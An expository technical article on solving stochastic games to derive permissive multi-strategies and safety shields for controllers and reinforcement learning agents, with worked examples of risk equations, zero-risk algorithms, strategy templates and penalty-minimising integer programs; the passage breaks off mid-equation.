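# Permissive strategies and safety shields from solved stochastic games

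## Stochastic games, strategies and shields

A stochastic game mathematically models a decision-maker whose surroundings are partly random and partly controlled by someone else. Engineers use these games to design controllers for robots, vehicles and machines. One player represents the controller and the other its environment, while chance determines what neither player controls, such as whether a sensor fails or a radio message arrives. Solving the game means working out how well the controller can do against the worst possible environment. This usually produces a strategy, a rule that picks an action for the controller in every situation.

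The same calculation can also give a whole set of acceptable actions for each situation. A rule that offers such sets instead of single actions is called a permissive strategy, or multi-strategy. A shield is a component that keeps an agent within these sets at run time by limiting or replacing its actions. The agent is typically a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Without a shield, it would try dangerous actions too. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes deriving the shield from a formal safety requirement and an abstract model of the environment, without using the agent's learning objective.

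### The game and its players

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) defines a turn-based stochastic game by a finite set of states, each belonging to one of two players, a starting state, and a finite set of actions. Each state has some enabled actions, each with a probability distribution over next states. In a play, the owner of the current state picks an enabled action, the next state is drawn at random from that action's distribution, and the owner of the new state moves next. If one player owns no states, the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which there is one decision-maker and everything else is chance.

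A strategy maps the history of the play so far to a choice of action, possibly a random one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a policy. A strategy is memoryless if it looks only at the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. Once both players have fixed their strategies, only chance remains, so every event has a definite probability, including the play ever entering a bad state. Dräger and colleagues call a controller strategy sound for a requirement if the requirement holds against every environment strategy.

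The running example is a cart that repeatedly makes deliveries from a depot, A. For each trip, the cart chooses either a wide lane or a narrow one, and then the environment takes its turn.

| State | Who picks | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (depot) | controller | wide | the cart enters the wide lane |
| A (depot) | controller | narrow | the cart enters the narrow lane |
| Wide lane | environment | let through | delivery, back to A |
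| Wide lane | environment | block | no delivery, back to A unharmed |
| Narrow lane | environment | let through | delivery, back to A |
| Narrow lane | environment | push | crash with probability 0.1, otherwise delivery and back to A |

The crash is the only bad state, and the play never leaves it.

### State risk and action risk

The risk of a state is the probability of ever reaching a bad state from there when the controller plays its safest strategy and the environment its most harmful one. With $\sigma$ for the controller's strategy and $\pi$ for the environment's,

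$$r(s) = \inf_{\sigma}\ \sup_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{s}^{\sigma,\pi}(\text{reach a bad state}).$$

The value is the same whichever player chooses a strategy first, although the formula seems to favour the environment by letting it respond to a strategy already chosen. Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger (2024) restate this classical result in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*.

Nobody computes the risk by going through strategies. The numbers satisfy a system of equations, the Bellman equations, which tie each state to its successors. Write $\delta(s,a)(s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. Then

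$$r(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is bad,}\\ \min_{a} \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\, r(s') & \text{if the controller owns } s,\\ \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\, r(s') & \text{if the environment owns } s. \end{cases}$$

The sum inside the minimum is the action risk, $r(s,a)$, and nearly everything about shields depends on it. It is the probability of reaching a bad state if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then plays as safely as possible. The risk of a controller state is the smallest of its action risks.

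Let $x$ be the cart's risk at A. In the wide lane, both of the environment's options send the cart back to A, so the risk there is also $x$. In the narrow lane, the environment can let the cart through, which gives risk $x$, or push it, which gives risk $0.1 + 0.9x$. Pushing never gives the lower risk, so the equation at A is $x = \min(x,\ 0.1 + 0.9x)$. This simplifies to $x = x$, which every number between 0 and 1 solves.

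When the play can stay in a loop forever, the equations become circular. Here, A is as risky as the wide lane, which is as risky as A. The right solution is the least one, because a crash counts only if it happens after finitely many moves, and going round the loop adds no crashes. So the state risk at A is 0, the action risk of the wide lane is 0, and the action risk of the narrow lane is $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0 = 0.1$, which is the risk of taking the narrow lane once and the wide lane from then on.

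Some papers instead use the safety value, which is the probability of never reaching a bad state, or one minus the risk. The safety value is the greatest solution rather than the least, as *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) notes for safety and reachability objectives.

Solvers usually find the least solution by value iteration. They start with 1 at the bad states and 0 everywhere else, put these numbers into the right-hand side of the equations, and repeat with the results. After $h$ rounds the numbers are the risks of reaching a bad state within $h$ moves. For the cart, the first round raises the narrow lane to 0.1 and nothing changes after that. Starting from 1 everywhere would keep A at 1 in every round.

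Value iteration can converge slowly on larger models. Its estimate approaches the true risk from below, so a solver that stops early reports actions as safer than they are. Azeem and colleagues give a one-state example in which each step stays put with probability 0.98, hits the target with probability 0.01 and otherwise ends in a harmless sink. The true value is 0.5, but ten rounds of plain value iteration reach only about 0.09. A solver can avoid this error by also computing an upper bound and stopping when the two bounds are close. In this example, the usual way of doing so takes 682 rounds to reach a precision of one in a million, while the variant that Azeem and colleagues extend to games takes one round.

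### What the number depends on

The narrow lane's risk of 0.1 depends on what is treated as an opponent's choice and what is treated as chance. If a year of observation showed that pushes occur at random on half of the trips, the push could be modelled as a coin toss. The game would then become an MDP, and the action risk would drop to 0.05. If instead nobody trusted even the crash probability, the environment could control both the push and whether it ends in a crash, and the risk would be 1.

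Könighofer and colleagues illustrate both of these extremes with a delivery drone in the wind. They give two reasons for leaving chance out altogether: there may be too little data to estimate probabilities, or the other party may really be an adversary. But such a model treats likely and very unlikely accidents alike, and may rule out almost every action. A stochastic game sits between the extremes, and seems the natural choice when some uncertainty has known frequencies (slipping wheels, say) and some does not (other drivers).

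The risks also depend on the time horizon. Suppose the wide lane carried a crash probability of one in a million per trip. Since the cart never stops making trips, it would eventually crash with probability one. The state risk at A and both action risks would then be 1, so we could no longer use them to compare the lanes. For this reason Könighofer and colleagues often count only the bad states that the agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. Over ten trips, the wide lane would have a risk of about 0.00001 and the narrow lane, taken once, about 0.1.

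### Why one optimal strategy is often too little

The cart's only strategy with risk 0 is to take the wide lane every time. If the environment always blocks, a cart following this strategy never delivers anything. If the wide lane closes for repairs, the strategy doesn't specify an alternative, although the solved equations include one and give its risk.

Dräger and colleagues want controllers to cope when an action they rely on becomes unavailable at run time, or when a further constraint makes some actions preferable to others. A controller with several acceptable actions can adapt immediately, whereas one with a single action would need a new solution of the game. They penalize every action that a multi-strategy rules out, and aim to keep the total penalty low while still meeting the requirement.

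Permissive strategies are also useful for learning. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) consider a robot that crosses a room while a janitor moves around in it. The robot has a model of how the janitor moves, but the cost of each of its own movements depends on the floor surface, and it learns that cost only by making the movement. Verification alone cannot find the lowest-cost safe route because the costs are unknown. Ordinary learning could find it, but the robot might run into the janitor while exploring. The robot therefore needs a large enough set of safe behaviours to explore, since a single safe strategy would leave it nothing to learn.

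### Where the two ideas come from

The goal of forbidding as little as possible predates the terms "permissive strategy" and "shield". In the early 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisors for systems such as factory lines, which move from state to state through discrete events. A supervisor must keep the system within a specification, but it can disable only some events, such as the start of a machine, and not others, such as its breakdown. As Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a supervisor that disables everything it can will often comply, so the theory asks for the maximally permissive one. The founding journal paper, Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduces the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest enforceable behaviour within the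 legal one. A unique largest one always exists if the supervisor sees every event. The theory had a cool reception, and Wonham, Cai and Rudie quote an anonymous reviewer who thought finite automata "have no place in control engineering". They also describe how state-space explosion soon hindered the theory's use in practice. Ten machines with five states each already give a model of about ten million states.

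Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) brought permissive strategies into game theory with *Permissive strategies*. The paper studies parity games, which contain no chance and whose winner depends on what happens infinitely often, so they can express requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". These games may have no most permissive winning strategy. For example, a strategy might allow up to five detours through an undesirable position and still win. A strategy that allows six would then also win, and there is no largest limit, because any finite number of detours is safe but infinitely many would lose. Bernet and colleagues show that a most permissive strategy exists only when the game is essentially a safety game, which the player wins by avoiding bad positions. For other parity games, they prove instead that there is always a winning strategy that includes all behaviours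 of all memoryless winning strategies.

Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The full design, with its sensors, pedestrian buttons and timing optimisation, may be too complex to verify, but it has only a few critical properties. For example, the lights must never be green on both roads, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The method solves safety games to build a shield, a small circuit that monitors the controller's output and corrects it when necessary. The corrected output must satisfy the critical properties (correctness), and the shield may change the output only when it would otherwise violate one of them, and then as little as possible (minimum interference).

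By then, permissive strategies were also being used in learning. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) first extract a permissive strategy from a game and then let a learner search within it for the behaviour with the highest reward. Junges and colleagues did much the same for MDPs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* and named two advantages over these earlier methods. The computation needed to build a shield depends only on the safety requirement and a coarse model of the environment, however complicated the rest of the task is, and the method also works with learners that approximate their value estimates, as neural networks do.

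One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Inflow can reach 2 litres per second, and the valve, once open, has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because with no outflow the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close. A monitor that reacted only to a full tank would act too late. The shield can act earlier because solving the game identifies in advance when opening the valve could lead to an overflow.

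The two lines of research have since become closely related. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's intended choice, which may be random, and returns the choice the system will carry out. Under some additional constraints, a pre-shield, which gives the agent its options before it chooses, is a permissive controller in the sense of Dräger and colleagues.

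## From a solved game to a set of allowed actions

Suppose first that the controller must avoid the bad states with probability one. An algorithm can then find the allowed actions without computing any risks, because it only needs each action's support, the set of next states that have positive probability after that action.

### The algorithm for zero risk

The algorithm marks the states from which the environment can give the play some chance of failing. These are the lost states.

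1. Mark every bad state as lost.
2. Mark a controller state as lost if every one of its actions has a lost state in its support.
3. Mark an environment state as lost if at least one of its actions has a lost state in its support.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round marks nothing new.
5. In each controller state that remains, allow exactly the actions whose whole support remains.

Step 5 leaves every remaining controller state with at least one action, because step 2 marks any controller state that has none.

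In the cart example, only the crash is lost at the start. The first round marks the narrow lane, where a push may cause a crash. The wide lane stays unmarked because both of the environment's actions there lead back to the depot, and the depot stays unmarked because the cart can still choose the wide lane. The next round marks nothing, so the depot and the wide lane remain, and the only allowed action at the depot is to take the wide lane.

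Every round except the last marks at least one state, so the algorithm always stops. For games without chance, *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) gives pseudocode that runs in time proportional to the number of positions plus the number of moves. Adding chance changes the running time little, because the algorithm has to look at each transition only once if it keeps count of how many actions in each controller state still avoid the lost states.

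From a state marked as lost in round $k$, the environment can bring about a failure within $k$ moves, so the round number also indicates how close the state is to failure. Hsain and Almuhammadi use this to study how well a small computer network withstands an attacker. Five machines with five possible statuses each, plus a record of whose turn it is, give 6,250 states. Tracking the safety requirement and the attacker's budget raises the number to 150,000. In all five versions of the network that they solved, the marking ended after four rounds, and at least 97% of the newly marked states were marked in the first two, so most of them were only one or two moves from a failure.

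### Why the set is sound and as large as possible

Soundness follows by induction on the steps of a play that starts in a remaining state. If the controller owns the current state, every allowed action leads only to remaining states. If the environment owns it, all of its actions lead only to remaining states, since otherwise step 3 would have marked it. The play therefore never leaves the remaining states, none of which is bad. This holds for every such play, even those with probability zero.

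The set also allows every safe strategy. Let $p$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the game. From a state marked in round $k$, the environment can reach a bad state within $k$ moves with probability at least $p^k$, whatever the controller does. For $k = 0$ the state is already bad. In a state marked in round $k+1$, every action if the controller moves, or some action if the environment moves, leads to a state marked earlier with probability at least $p$. From there the environment can reach a bad state with probability at least $p^k$, so the total probability is at least $p^{k+1}$.

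Suppose the controller uses a blocked action with positive probability against some environment strategy. The environment can follow that strategy until the blocked action leads to a lost state, then switch to the attack just described, so the play fails with positive probability. Therefore, a strategy that starts in a remaining state has zero risk exactly when it uses only allowed actions.

For games without chance this result is well known. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, restate it in terms of moves, saying that forbidding every controller move from a winning position to a losing one is enough to win, and that no weaker restriction is. Heck and colleagues stress how convenient this is for shields, which can check one action at a time, with no memory of the past, and still guarantee the safety of the whole run.

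The algorithm uses no probabilities, and the proofs only require them to be positive. Changing the cart's crash probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or to one in a million, does not change the allowed set. In effect, the algorithm treats chance as a second opponent. Badly estimated probabilities therefore do not affect the set, but leaving a possible outcome out of the model can, as a later section discusses. The set is also very cautious. If the wide lane had a one-in-a-million chance of a crash per trip, the first round would mark both lanes and the second would mark the depot, leaving no states and no allowed actions.

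### When some risk is unavoidable

Even where the state risk is positive, the controller can avoid adding to it. Suppose the cart starts on a hilltop and must reach the depot, where the risk is 0. One route crosses an icy bridge, where the cart crashes with probability 0.1.

| Action on the hilltop | What follows | Action risk |
|---|---|---|
| ramp | crash with probability 0.02, otherwise the depot | 0.02 |
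| detour | the icy bridge with probability 0.2, otherwise the depot | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| shortcut | crash with probability 0.05, otherwise the depot | 0.05 |

The state risk on the hilltop is 0.02, the smallest of the three. An action is value-preserving if its action risk equals the state risk,

$$r(s,a) = r(s),$$

so the ramp and the detour qualify and the shortcut does not. Heck and colleagues define these actions for MDPs and call them simply "safe actions", although they may carry some risk. Their basic shield removes all other actions from the agent's intended choice and rescales the rest. An agent that wanted to take the ramp with probability 0.3, the detour with 0.2 and the shortcut with 0.5 would end up taking the ramp with 0.6 and the detour with 0.4. If the agent wanted only the shortcut, the shield would pick uniformly between the ramp and the detour.

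In a state with risk 0, the value-preserving actions are exactly those that the zero-risk algorithm allows. In a state with risk 1, every action is value-preserving, because an action's risk cannot be lower than the state's risk or higher than 1. The rule then restricts nothing. This is reasonable if the environment is as hostile as modelled, but it misses a chance to reduce risk if the environment is milder and some actions are safer than others.

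Any mixture of value-preserving actions is optimal for avoiding bad states. The controller may randomise among them and may change its preferences as the play goes on. To see why, follow the state risk along a play $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ In a controller state, each action in the mixture has an action risk equal to $r(s_n)$, so the expected risk of the next state is also $r(s_n)$. In an environment state, $r(s_n)$ is the largest action risk, so no choice by the environment can make the expected risk of the next state any higher. In both cases

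$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_{n+1}) \mid s_0,\dots,s_n\big] \le r(s_n).$$

Averaging over all plays gives $\mathbb{E}[r(s_n)] \le r(s_0)$ for every $n$. Bad states have risk 1 and the play never leaves them, so the probability of having failed by step $n$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[r(s_n)]$. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{failure by step } n) \le \mathbb{E}[r(s_n)] \le r(s_0).$$

The bound does not depend on $n$, so it also holds for the probability of ever failing. The mixture is optimal because no strategy can guarantee less than $r(s_0)$.

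The state risk can still rise in a particular play, even though its average stays the same. When a cart takes the detour, its risk goes from 0.02 to 0.1 if it ends up at the bridge, and to 0 if it reaches the depot directly.

Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, prove a more general version. Suppose each state has a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for every state outside a chosen safe region, and that inside the region this number never rises in expectation, whatever the environment does. Then the probability of ever leaving the region is at most the number at the starting state. In one of their examples, a robot can reach a factory by a safe path or by a risky one, on which it gets stuck with probability 0.5. If the fork has the number 0.25, the factory 0 and the stuck state 1, the robot may take the risky path with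 any probability up to one half, since $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If the fork instead has its true state risk of 0, the robot must take the safe path.

The state risks are the smallest numbers that a controller can keep from rising, in expectation, from every state. No action has a risk below the state risk, so the mixture's average risk can equal the state risk only if every action in the mixture has that same risk. The condition on the mixture therefore becomes a condition on each action separately.

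Unlike the zero-risk set, the value-preserving set can block strategies that are just as good from the starting state. Suppose a dispatcher, controlled by the environment, sends the cart either to the hilltop or straight to the depot, and the starting risk is 0.02. If the dispatcher picks the depot, the controller could take the narrow lane once with probability 0.2, at a risk of $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, and still keep the original guarantee. The value-preserving set excludes the narrow lane there because the state risk at the depot is 0. This cannot happen in an MDP, which has no opponent whose mistakes the controller could exploit, so any strategy that uses an action outside the set with positive probability fails more often than necessary.

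The test for equality also depends on exact probabilities, not just on supports. If the ramp's crash probability were 0.021 instead of 0.02, only the detour would be value-preserving. Solvers that approximate the risks must compare them with some tolerance, which amounts to a threshold slightly above the minimum risk. A later section covers such thresholds.

### Why this fails for reaching a goal

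The same rule can fail for a controller whose objective is to reach a goal. Let $v(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the goal that the controller can guarantee from state $s$, and allow every action that preserves this value. Consider a state with two actions, "wait", which stays in the same state, and "go", which reaches the goal. Both actions preserve the value 1 because the controller can always go later, so a controller that waits forever uses only allowed actions but never reaches the goal.

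The expectation argument still applies to a goal, but it gives an upper bound where the controller needs a lower bound. Under value-preserving actions, the expected value stays at 1, and the probability of having reached the goal by step $n$ is at most the expected value at that step. An upper bound suffices for avoiding a bad state, but it doesn't guarantee reaching a goal, because the value can stay at 1 forever without the play arriving there.

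Giving "go" a positive probability at every step is not enough either. If the controller chooses "go" with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it waits forever with probability 1/2. If it chose "go" with the same positive probability at every step, however small, it would arrive with probability one.

Safe sets have a similar problem. A cart that keeps to its zero-risk set, the wide lane, never delivers anything if the environment always blocks that lane. Suppose the cart also had a third action at the depot, waiting, which left it where it was. Waiting has risk 0, so the set would allow it, and the cart could fail to deliver even if the environment never blocked the lane.

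These two failures need different remedies. No strategy can deliver at zero risk against an environment that always blocks, so no rule about the controller's choices will help. Either the controller has to accept some risk or the model has to limit the environment. Hsain and Almuhammadi limit the environment by letting the user specify which moves the adversary may make, for example by giving an attacker a budget of destructive actions. Step 3 then ignores any environment move that breaks the limit, and they prove that this can only enlarge the set of remaining states. They warn against treating a broken limit as a bad state, because the environment could then cause a "failure" by breaking its own rule, and the bad marking could spread through the whole game. For the cart, a limit of five blocked trips in a row would guarantee at least one delivery in every six trips through the wide lane.

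Even then, a safe set is a poor predictor of how well a system will perform. In the network study, two layouts passed the safety check with nearly identical structural scores. When trained attackers played against trained defenders, with both confined to the safe region, an average of 22.7% of the machines were clean in one layout and 80.7% in the other.

### Strategy templates

The controller chooses whether to wait forever, so a condition on its choices can rule this out. If the wide lane is blocked at random on half of the trips, a cart that keeps trying can deliver infinitely often with probability one and no risk of a crash. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck introduced strategy templates to express such conditions in games without chance. A template combines three kinds of condition.

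| Part of the template | Condition on the controller |
|---|---|
| Prohibited actions | Never take them. |
| Live-groups | If the play visits the states of a group infinitely often, take some action from the group infinitely often. |
| Co-live actions | Take them only finitely often. |

For the cart, the narrow lane is prohibited and the wide lane forms a live-group by itself. The cart may wait as long as it likes between trips, but it must keep making trips. Making waiting co-live would also work, but it would needlessly forbid the cart from waiting infinitely often. In the wait/go example, "wait" is co-live, so the controller may wait any finite number of times.

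Templates also avoid the problem that Bernet and colleagues found in parity games, where there is no largest safe limit on detours. A template needs no numerical limit because it can require that the detours eventually stop. However, no finite part of a run can show that the controller has violated this requirement, so a shield that only compares the current action with a list of allowed actions cannot enforce it.

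*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends templates to stochastic games for almost-sure winning, where the controller meets its requirement with probability one against every environment. Its constructions cover parity requirements and four special cases: staying in a set of states, reaching it, visiting it infinitely often, and eventually staying in it forever. In a parity game each state has a number, and in this paper the controller wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often during the play is even.

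For a requirement to stay in a set, the template prohibits only the actions that leave the winning region, which is again the zero-risk set. For a requirement to reach a goal, the algorithm first finds the states from which the play reaches the goal with probability one whatever the players do. It then marks as co-live every controller move that stays among the other winning states. In the wait/go example, the only co-live move is "wait". For a target that the play must visit infinitely often, the algorithm works outwards from the target in layers and adds a live-group for each layer, so that the controller keeps moving towards the target.

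For parity objectives, the algorithm replaces each chance state with a gadget, a small arrangement of controller and environment states that earlier work showed preserves almost-sure winning. The resulting game has no chance states, so the construction of Anand and colleagues can produce a template for it. Deleting the gadgets' moves from that template gives a template for the original game.

According to the theorems, these templates are winning, but the paper's definition of "winning" is too strict for a game with chance. Under that definition, every path that satisfies the template must meet the requirement, even a path with probability zero, such as one where a fair coin comes up tails forever. Baier and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a template as winning if every strategy that satisfies it with probability one also meets the requirement with probability one.

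A controller still needs a strategy it can run. Anand and colleagues delete the prohibited and co-live actions and alternate between the rest. Phalakarn and colleagues keep the co-live actions but make them gradually less likely. All actions start with weight 1, and the controller picks each with probability proportional to its weight. Each use of a co-live action multiplies its weight by a factor $\alpha < 1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ in the wait/go example, the controller waits with probability 1/2 at the first step, then 1/3, then 1/5, if it has waited every time before. It waits at least three times with probability 1/30, and forever with probability zero. Phalakarn and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy allows every path that the deletion method allows, and more if it ever uses a co-live action.

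The method also multiplies the weight of a live-group action by a factor $\beta \ge 1$ after each use, so that the play returns to its targets more often. Values above 1 seem risky when one state has actions from several live-groups. Suppose the cart must keep visiting two customers, each with its own live-group at the depot, and $\beta = 2$. Each visit to a customer then doubles the weight of visiting that customer again. The cart has about a 42% chance of visiting the same customer every time and never visiting the other. With $\beta = 1$, the cart visits both infinitely often with probability one.

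The 2024 conference paper does not cover positive winning, which only requires that the controller succeed with some probability above zero. This is a weak guarantee, since a success probability of one in a million would satisfy it. An extended version, *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024), gives constructions for both almost-sure and positive winning, for all five kinds of requirement. It appeared in a journal in 2025.

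The conference paper gives no bound on running time and reports no experiments. According to Baier and colleagues, computing a template for almost-sure winning has the same time complexity as computing a single winning strategy, and neither version came with an implementation. The practical evidence therefore comes mostly from games without chance. Phalakarn and colleagues report that, in such games, Anand and colleagues found that adapting a template to an additional requirement was faster than solving the game again. But if a new requirement prohibits an action that a live-group relies on, such as taking the wide lane during repairs, the two templates conflict and the solver may have to start over.

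Baier and colleagues built a proof-of-concept tool that computes templates through the gadget construction and combines them with the numbers described above, which never rise in expectation. The numbers keep the play in a chosen region with at least a given probability. The template ensures that, with probability one, the play either meets the requirement or leaves the region. Together they guarantee that the controller meets the requirement with at least the given probability. This also solves the wait/go problem in games where some risk is unavoidable, because the numbers limit the risk and the template keeps the controller from waiting forever. When the aim is to do as well as possible from every state, every strategy that follows both parts is optimal, and there is always at least one such strategy.

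## Allowing as many actions as possible under a quantitative requirement

The value-preserving rule allows only actions that are as safe as the safest one available. A user who accepts some extra risk can allow more actions. Suppose the cart must cross two hills in a row. On each hill it can take a ramp, where it crashes with probability 0.02, or a shortcut, where it crashes with probability 0.05. With two ramps, the total crash probability is about 0.04. If the user accepts a total of up to 0.08, the cart can take one shortcut, for a total of about 0.07, but not two, which would bring it to almost 0.10.

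Allowing the shortcut on either hill is therefore sound, but allowing it on both is not, so there is no largest set of allowed actions. For games without probabilities, *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls a winning strategy maximally permissive if it subsumes every other winning strategy. Neither choice on the hills would meet this definition, because neither subsumes the other.

To choose in such cases, Dräger and colleagues look for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty for disallowed actions. The requirement can set an upper or lower bound on the probability of reaching certain states or on the expected total reward. The reward may also be a quantity to keep low, such as time or energy.

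### Multi-strategies, compliance and soundness

A deterministic multi-strategy gives each controller state one non-empty set of allowed actions. A randomised multi-strategy draws the set at random on each visit, and the controller then chooses from whatever set came up. Write $\theta(s)(B)$ for the probability that the multi-strategy $\theta$ offers the set $B$ in state $s$. A controller strategy $\sigma$ complies with $\theta$ if there is a distribution $d_{s,B}$ over the actions in each set $B$ such that

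$$\sigma(s)(a) = \sum_{B \ni a} \theta(s)(B)\, d_{s,B}(a).$$

For example, suppose a multi-strategy offers a robot both east and south with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3, and only east with probability 0.2. A compliant strategy can go east with any probability from 0.2 to 0.7.

A multi-strategy is sound if every compliant strategy meets the requirement against every environment strategy. To check soundness, we can therefore remove the disallowed actions and treat both players as a single opponent trying to violate the requirement, which turns the game into an MDP. This makes it easy to check whether a given multi-strategy is sound, although finding a good one is hard.

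The framework covers only memoryless multi-strategies, which limits what the cart at the depot can be allowed to do. With a safety threshold of 0.1, the cart could take the narrow lane once and the wide lane from then on. But a memoryless multi-strategy that ever offers the narrow lane keeps offering it, and a cart that takes it whenever it can will eventually crash with probability one. Offering the lane on only 1% of visits delays the crash, but the probability of eventually crashing is still one.

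Dräger and colleagues' main example is a robot that moves between four locations while a second robot, controlled by the environment, may get in its way.

| Location | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest (start) | south | southwest |
| Northwest (start) | east | northeast if let through; if impeded, northeast with probability 0.25, otherwise no progress |
| Northeast | south | southeast, the goal |
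| Southwest | east | the goal if let through; if impeded, the goal with probability 0.4, otherwise no progress |
| Southwest | north | northwest with probability 0.7, otherwise the same as trying east |

Each action counts as one move, and the requirement limits the expected number of moves to the goal. If the robot goes south first and the other robot always impedes it, getting east takes 2.5 attempts on average, for a total of 3.5 moves. If it goes east first, it needs four attempts on average and then one move south, for a total of 5. If it goes south and then keeps trying to go north, it often ends up back where it started, and the average rises to about 15.17 moves.

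With a limit of 5 moves, the multi-strategy that allows both directions at the start and only east in the southwest is sound. The value-preserving rule would also disallow going east at the start, because that is slower than the best route.

### Two ways of adding up penalties

Let $\psi(s,a)$ be the penalty for disallowing action $a$ in state $s$. The local penalty in a state is the expected penalty of the actions missing from the offered set:

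$$\text{pen}_{\text{loc}}(\theta,s) = \sum_{B} \theta(s)(B) \sum_{a \notin B} \psi(s,a).$$

The static penalty adds this up over all controller states, whether or not the play ever visits them:

$$\text{pen}_{\text{sta}}(\theta) = \sum_{s} \text{pen}_{\text{loc}}(\theta,s).$$

The dynamic penalty adds it up along a run, counting every visit, and takes the worst case over the environment's strategies and the controller's compliant ones. With $\text{pen}_{\text{loc}}$ set to 0 in environment states,

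$$\text{pen}_{\text{dyn}}(\theta) = \sup_{\sigma,\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\sigma,\pi}\Big[\sum_{n} \text{pen}_{\text{loc}}(\theta,s_n)\Big].$$

In the robot example, disallowing any action carries a penalty of 1. The multi-strategy for the limit of 5 moves disallows only north in the southwest, so its static penalty is 1. Its dynamic penalty is 2.5, because a robot that goes south first spends an average of 2.5 moves in the southwest and can't go north on any of them. With a limit of 16 moves, the multi-strategy can allow every action because even the worst route takes only 15.17 moves, so both penalties are 0.

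A randomised multi-strategy can achieve a lower penalty within the limit of 5. In the southwest, it offers only east with probability 0.7, and both east and north with probability 0.3. The worst case is still 5 moves, and the static penalty falls to 0.7. (The journal article prints "north" for "east" in the first of these sets, which would break the limit. The correct version is in Ujma's 2015 thesis, *On Verification and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems at Runtime*. Ujma is one of the article's five authors.) The limit still holds because the southern route has 1.5 moves to spare. Offering north with a probability of about 0.33 would use up this margin and reduce the penalty to about 0.67, the lowest possible.

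### Randomisation, missing optima and complexity

A multi-strategy sometimes needs to randomise, although an ordinary controller for these requirements never does. The multi-strategy has to balance the requirement against the penalty, and randomising allows compromises between the deterministic ones. A single controller with several objectives may need to randomise for the same reason.

A drawback of randomisation is that, under static penalties, there may be no best randomised multi-strategy. The proof essentially uses the wait/go example. If the multi-strategy withholds "wait" with any positive probability, the controller reaches the goal with probability one. The penalty can therefore be as close to 0 as one likes, but a penalty of exactly 0 lets the controller wait forever. Deterministic multi-strategies don't have this problem, since there are only finitely many of them.

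For dynamic penalties, Dräger and colleagues leave open whether a best randomised multi-strategy always exists. The wait/go example does not settle the question, because if the multi-strategy withholds "wait" with probability $\varepsilon$, the controller can stay for $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average and incurs a penalty of $\varepsilon$ at each step, so the total is 1 whatever $\varepsilon$ is.

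Deciding whether a sound multi-strategy exists with at most a given penalty is NP-hard for both kinds of multi-strategy and both kinds of penalty. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with at least a given total value and at most a given total weight. In the simplest version, the game moves at random to one of $n$ states, one for each item. Each state has a useful action, which reaches a target with probability equal to the item's value, and a useless action, which loops. Disallowing the useless action adds the item's weight to the penalty and guarantees that the useful action is taken. A multi-strategy that has a low enough penalty and reaches the target with high enough probability therefore gives a solution to the knapsack problem.

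The two hills are a small example of the same difficulty. For a single strategy, choosing the best action in each state gives the best strategy overall. With multi-strategies, as Ujma points out, the solver must weigh trade-offs between states, because slack used in one state is no longer available in another.

For deterministic multi-strategies the problem is also in NP, since a nondeterministic algorithm can guess the sets and check the resulting MDP in polynomial time. For randomised multi-strategies the known upper bound is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This bound follows from encoding the problem as polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, in which the unknown probabilities are multiplied by the unknown values.

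Lowering that bound would also settle how hard it is to decide whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number, a problem that had long been open in 2015. Square roots arise when a play passes through two states in turn and the requirement holds only if the product of their withholding probabilities is at least $x$. The penalty, which is the sum of the two probabilities, is then smallest when both equal $\sqrt{x}$.

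### The integer program

To find multi-strategies in practice, Dräger and colleagues use mixed integer linear programming. Such a program minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and some of its variables have to be whole numbers. For a deterministic multi-strategy, static penalties and a requirement that the expected reward from the starting state $\bar{s}$ be at least $b$, the core of the program is

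$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} (1-y_{s,a})\,\psi(s,a) \;-\; x_{\bar{s}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{\bar{s}} \ge b,\\
& \textstyle\sum_a y_{s,a} \ge 1 && \text{(controller states)},\\
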